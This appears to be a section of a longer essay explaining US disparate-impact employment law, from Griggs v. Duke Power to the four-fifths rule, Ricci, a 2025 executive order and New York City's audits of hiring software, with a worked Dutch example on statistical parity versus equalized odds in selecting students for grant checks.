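Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power company that had kept black workers in its lowest-paid department. When the act took effect, the company began to require a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for the better departments. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of black men. White employees hired earlier without diplomas continued to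 perform well in the better departments.

The court held that an employer may not use a requirement that excludes far more black applicants than white ones, even if the employer means no harm, unless the requirement is related to job performance. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, as opposed to *disparate treatment*, which is treating people differently on purpose.

The reasoning in *Griggs* does not depend on groups being equally talented. If a diploma has nothing to do with shovelling coal or running a boiler, requiring one is an arbitrary barrier however ability is distributed. Chief Justice Warren Burger even pointed to the inferior education that black workers had received in segregated schools, which is a reason to expect developed ability to differ between groups.

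In a footnote to *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court said that fair hiring should "ordinarily" produce a workforce "more or less representative" of the local population in time, unless there is some explanation. The government had accused a trucking company of deliberately keeping black and Hispanic workers out of long-distance driving. They made up 571 of its 6,472 employees but only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers, compared with about 161 if they had been equally represented. The government also presented evidence of more than 40 specific instances of discrimination, so the ruling didn't depend on the numbers alone.

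Later in 1977, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the court limited this expectation. Many people can drive a truck or quickly learn to, so the general population was a sensible comparison for drivers. For teachers, the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the area. Fair hiring seldom produces a large gap from the general population when nearly everybody can do the work, but it does so more often when few can, so the gap is then weaker evidence of discrimination. Comparing with qualified people protects the employer, but it ignores how the groups came to be unequally qualified.

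### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies turned the idea into a rule of thumb. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the first example selected 56 per cent of A's applicants and 38 per cent of B's, a ratio of 0.68, so it fails the test. Hertweck and colleagues describe the rule as statistical parity with some leeway. They add that sellers of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint, though the agencies meant it as a guide.

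With small numbers, a ratio below four fifths is almost uninformative, because chance alone often produces one. Suppose ten people from each of two groups apply, and each applicant has an even chance of selection. One group's rate will fall below four fifths of the other's 56 per cent of the time. With 1,000 applicants from each group, this will happen about once in a million times. The guidelines tell agencies to be careful with small numbers and to take smaller gaps seriously when they are statistically and practically significant.

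The ratio also falls as the employer becomes more selective. In the earlier example, where the two groups' average abilities differ by 0.2 standard deviations, an employer that hires everybody above the lower group's average has a ratio of 0.86 and passes. If it raises the cut-off by one standard deviation, the ratio falls to 0.75 and it fails.

### The employer's defence

Clara Watson, a black employee of a Texas bank, applied for four promotions around 1980 and lost each of them to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on supervisors' judgement. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that disparate-impact claims can cover subjective decisions like these as well as tests.

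Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices on this point, thought it "completely unrealistic" to assume that unlawful discrimination is the only reason people don't end up in jobs "in accord with the laws of chance". She worried that employers, unable to find and explain every innocent cause of an imbalance, might quietly adopt quotas to stay out of court. Her doubt is close to Sowell's, and it concerns the second step of the inference as much as talent, since even equally able people may want different jobs.

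She proposed making plaintiffs identify the practice that causes the gap and lightening the employer's burden. The court largely adopted this approach a year later, but Congress reversed part of it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under that statute, the worker must first show that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact.

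According to the Hoover Institution's account of his interview, Sowell objected that this reverses the normal burden of proof. The worker does carry the first burden, but a gap is often enough to meet it, and the employer then has to justify itself even though no one has shown bad intent. A defender can reply that the employer chose the test and holds the records, so it can find out much more easily than an applicant whether the test works. This reply relies on the argument from the costs of error, since C is low if the law at first demands only an explanation. But defending a lawsuit costs more than giving an explanation, and O'Connor feared that employers would adopt quotas to avoid being sued.

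The defence also means the law does not require equal rates. An employer may keep an accurate, relevant test that one group passes half as often if there is no better alternative. The presumption therefore applies to unexplained gaps, and a worker whose developed ability is lower because of bad schools is not helped by having equal native talent.

The 1991 act also banned a remedy that would have appealed to Roemer. In the 1980s the federal employment service reported many job-seekers' test scores as percentiles within their own racial group, so that employers who took the top scorers would hire a similar share of applicants from each group. The act forbade employers to adjust scores or use different pass marks by race or sex, so the employer who wanted to give applicants from B bonus points for a hard childhood could not lawfully award them for belonging to B.

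*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how the two halves of the law can conflict. New Haven held an exam for promotion to fire lieutenant, and 58 per cent of white candidates passed, against 32 per cent of black and 20 per cent of Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that an employer may not discard results because of the race of those who passed unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Failing the four-fifths rule was not strong enough evidence, since the exam might have been job-related.

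### The 2025 executive order

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order describes this liability as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ, even when everyone has an equal opportunity to succeed. It directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review those already under way.

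"Near insurmountable" is an overstatement, because the law lets employers defend any job-related practice. The phrase about equal opportunity also assumes what is in dispute, since people look at results to find out whether opportunities were equal. The order's supporters could fairly answer that the rule lets agencies act on gaps that have innocent causes, and that employers settle or change their tests to avoid the trouble.

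Agencies followed the order during 2025. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The 1991 provisions remained, because a president cannot repeal a statute, and workers could still sue employers themselves. But looking for gaps was now left to workers, and few rejected applicants know how many others an employer has rejected.

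### Audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, for sexes, races and combinations of the two. The result is the *impact ratio*, which the four-fifths rule also uses. The city set no minimum ratio, so the law allows a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as the employer publishes it.

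If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss gaps among the highest scorers. For example, if two groups have the same average but one has a slightly wider spread, half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, even if an employer that interviews only the highest scorers selects a much larger share of the group with the wider spread.

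The audits don't measure how well the people selected go on to perform, so they show a gap without the evidence that would help explain it. Since publication is the only penalty, a false alarm does only modest harm, and a weak presumption of equality may be enough to justify that risk. Employers still have a reason to prefer software with ratios near 1, whether or not it selects well.

In the Netherlands, the question arises when officials select people for investigation. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* discusses a framework for assessing risk profiles from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body. Under this framework, an official checking a profile for indirect discrimination must compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Researchers applied this test to a profile used to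 select students for closer checks on their government grants. Because selection is a burden here, a group is disadvantaged when its selection rate is too high.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, criticised the framework for recommending this test, a form of statistical parity, without mentioning error rates. They want officials to check base rates first, and an invented example shows why. Of 10,000 students, 8,000 belong to group A, where 4 per cent misuse their grant, and 2,000 belong to group B, where 8 per cent do. In both groups the profile flags 75 per cent of those who misuse the grant and 2.5 per cent of those who don't.

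| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8,000 (80%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Misuse the grant | 320 | 160 |
| Selected, among those who misuse it | 240 | 120 |
| Selected, among the others | 192 | 46 |
| All selected | 432 (72%) | 166 (28%) |

Group B makes up a fifth of the students but more than a quarter of those selected, so the profile fails the representativity test, although it satisfies equality of odds. If misuse were equally common in both groups, the same 166 selections would be a sign that the profile was unfair to B.

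The advice to check base rates is sound but difficult to follow. Officials learn about misuse mainly from the students they investigate, so if they have always investigated B more, they will have found more misuse in B even if the groups are alike. They could avoid this by investigating a random sample of 1,000 students from each group equally thoroughly. They would find about 40 cases in A and 80 in B if the rates in the example were true, and about as many in each if the groups were alike. They would then have an estimate of the difference and would not need to presume equality or inequality. This check is harder in hiring, because an employer would have to hire applicants at random to find out how well those it normally rejects would perform.
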